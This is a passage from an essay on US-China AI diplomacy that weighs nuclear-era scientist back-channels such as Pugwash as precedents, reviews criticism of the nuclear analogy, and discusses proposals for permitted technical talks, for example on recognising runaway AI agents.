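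There is a political opening, but it is narrow. Participants in a dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought views of AI's risks were converging across international meetings, and both governments have agreed to talk about dangers that neither wants. Yet the November chip rule came days before Trump and Xi met, and China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries. The officials who are supposed to exchange warnings about AI work for governments that are still trying to weaken each other's AI industries.

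Experts also disagree more deeply about the danger of AI than the Cold War scientists did about nuclear war. Shchukin and Rathjens argued about missile defences, but neither doubted that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Amadori and colleagues divide opinion on AI into three camps. The first expects AI to let a single country dominate the rest. The second expects people to lose control of it, perhaps fatally. The third expects it to take over much human work without either of those outcomes. A Chinese official from the third camp who learns of an American safety problem may see a faulty product, while one from the first may see a chance to catch up.

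Time is probably the hardest condition to meet. Eight years passed between the Udaipur paper on missile defence and the ABM Treaty, and the weapons changed fairly slowly in that time. According to the United Nations panel, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate it grows between three and eight times between annual meetings, and a list of dangerous abilities could be out of date before it is translated.

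Some topics go out of date more slowly than others. A method for telling whether an intruder is a person or a runaway AI agent would need regular updates, but an agreement on whom to call should last for years. A small group that meets online every month could also keep up with changes in AI better than a large conference.

### The argument over the nuclear comparison

All this assumes that nuclear history is a sensible guide to AI, which many researchers dispute. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Their main justification for the comparison is that both technologies have peaceful and military uses and could do vast harm. Few other precedents involve rival great powers trying to control something that could destroy them both.

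Critics answer that a nuclear weapon is one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI also develops faster and is largely software, which is easier to hide and copy than uranium. Private companies lead the work, whereas governments built the bomb. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to convince everyone of the danger.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, since we learn something by discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is fair, but it makes the claim that the comparison is useful almost impossible to refute, because similarities and differences both count in its favour. The review also excluded works that did not use the nuclear case to advise on AI, so it is unsurprising that the remaining 43 present the case as helpful.

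In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. Beijing could likewise object that a freeze on AI would make American dominance permanent.

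Another study in the review, by Jeffrey Ding, looked at when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. Sharing the more complex devices required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because explaining them could expose sensitive information. Many AI safety methods are complex in this way.

Private companies' role may be the most important difference between AI and the earlier cases for unofficial contacts. Brezhnev could give up missile defences because his government owned them. If a Chinese scientist persuaded an American president that some kind of model was too dangerous to build, the president would still have to persuade Congress to pass a law, or the companies to act against their interests. China's leaders can direct their companies more easily, so the paradox of state strength may apply again: scientists would find Beijing harder to reach than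 Washington, but Beijing would be better able to act on their advice.

In some respects biology is a closer comparison for AI than missiles are, since research on germ weapons uses methods that also serve medicine. If so, the most relevant precedent is the biological weapons case, in which the scientists were fooled. Data centres are, however, harder to hide than germs, though that advantage would shrink if developers learned to train dangerous models on far fewer chips.

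### Proposals for an AI counterpart to Pugwash

IDAIS was designed with Pugwash in mind, and eminent Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on a text there. Other proposals would give scientists different jobs. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to join diplomats in leading arms control for military AI. They argue that negotiators do not yet have the tools to check an agreement and that only AI researchers can invent them. They also discuss confidence-building measures, which make military activity more transparent without limiting it. Such work would address the military questions that IDAIS has largely left alone.

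The United Nations panel has 40 members from all regions, and Yoshua Bengio is one of its two chairs. It publishes an annual report on the evidence and has declined to recommend policies. That makes it more like a scientific advisory body than Pugwash, where participants could try out an idea in private and drop it if their governments disliked it.

Neither arrangement gives an engineer from OpenAI permission to talk frankly to one from DeepSeek. Their employers and both governments could give this permission in writing, for a short list of subjects. A good first subject would be how to recognise a runaway agent on someone else's network, because both countries need to know this and engineers could discuss it without revealing how anyone trains a model. Written permission would also protect the participants if relations later worsened, as they did for the nuclear laboratories after the Cox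 report.

Official permission may limit participants to saying what both governments have cleared. It also weakens one of the main attractions of unofficial talks, which is that governments can disown them. These drawbacks would be serious in a broad discussion of intentions, but they matter less for an engineering problem.
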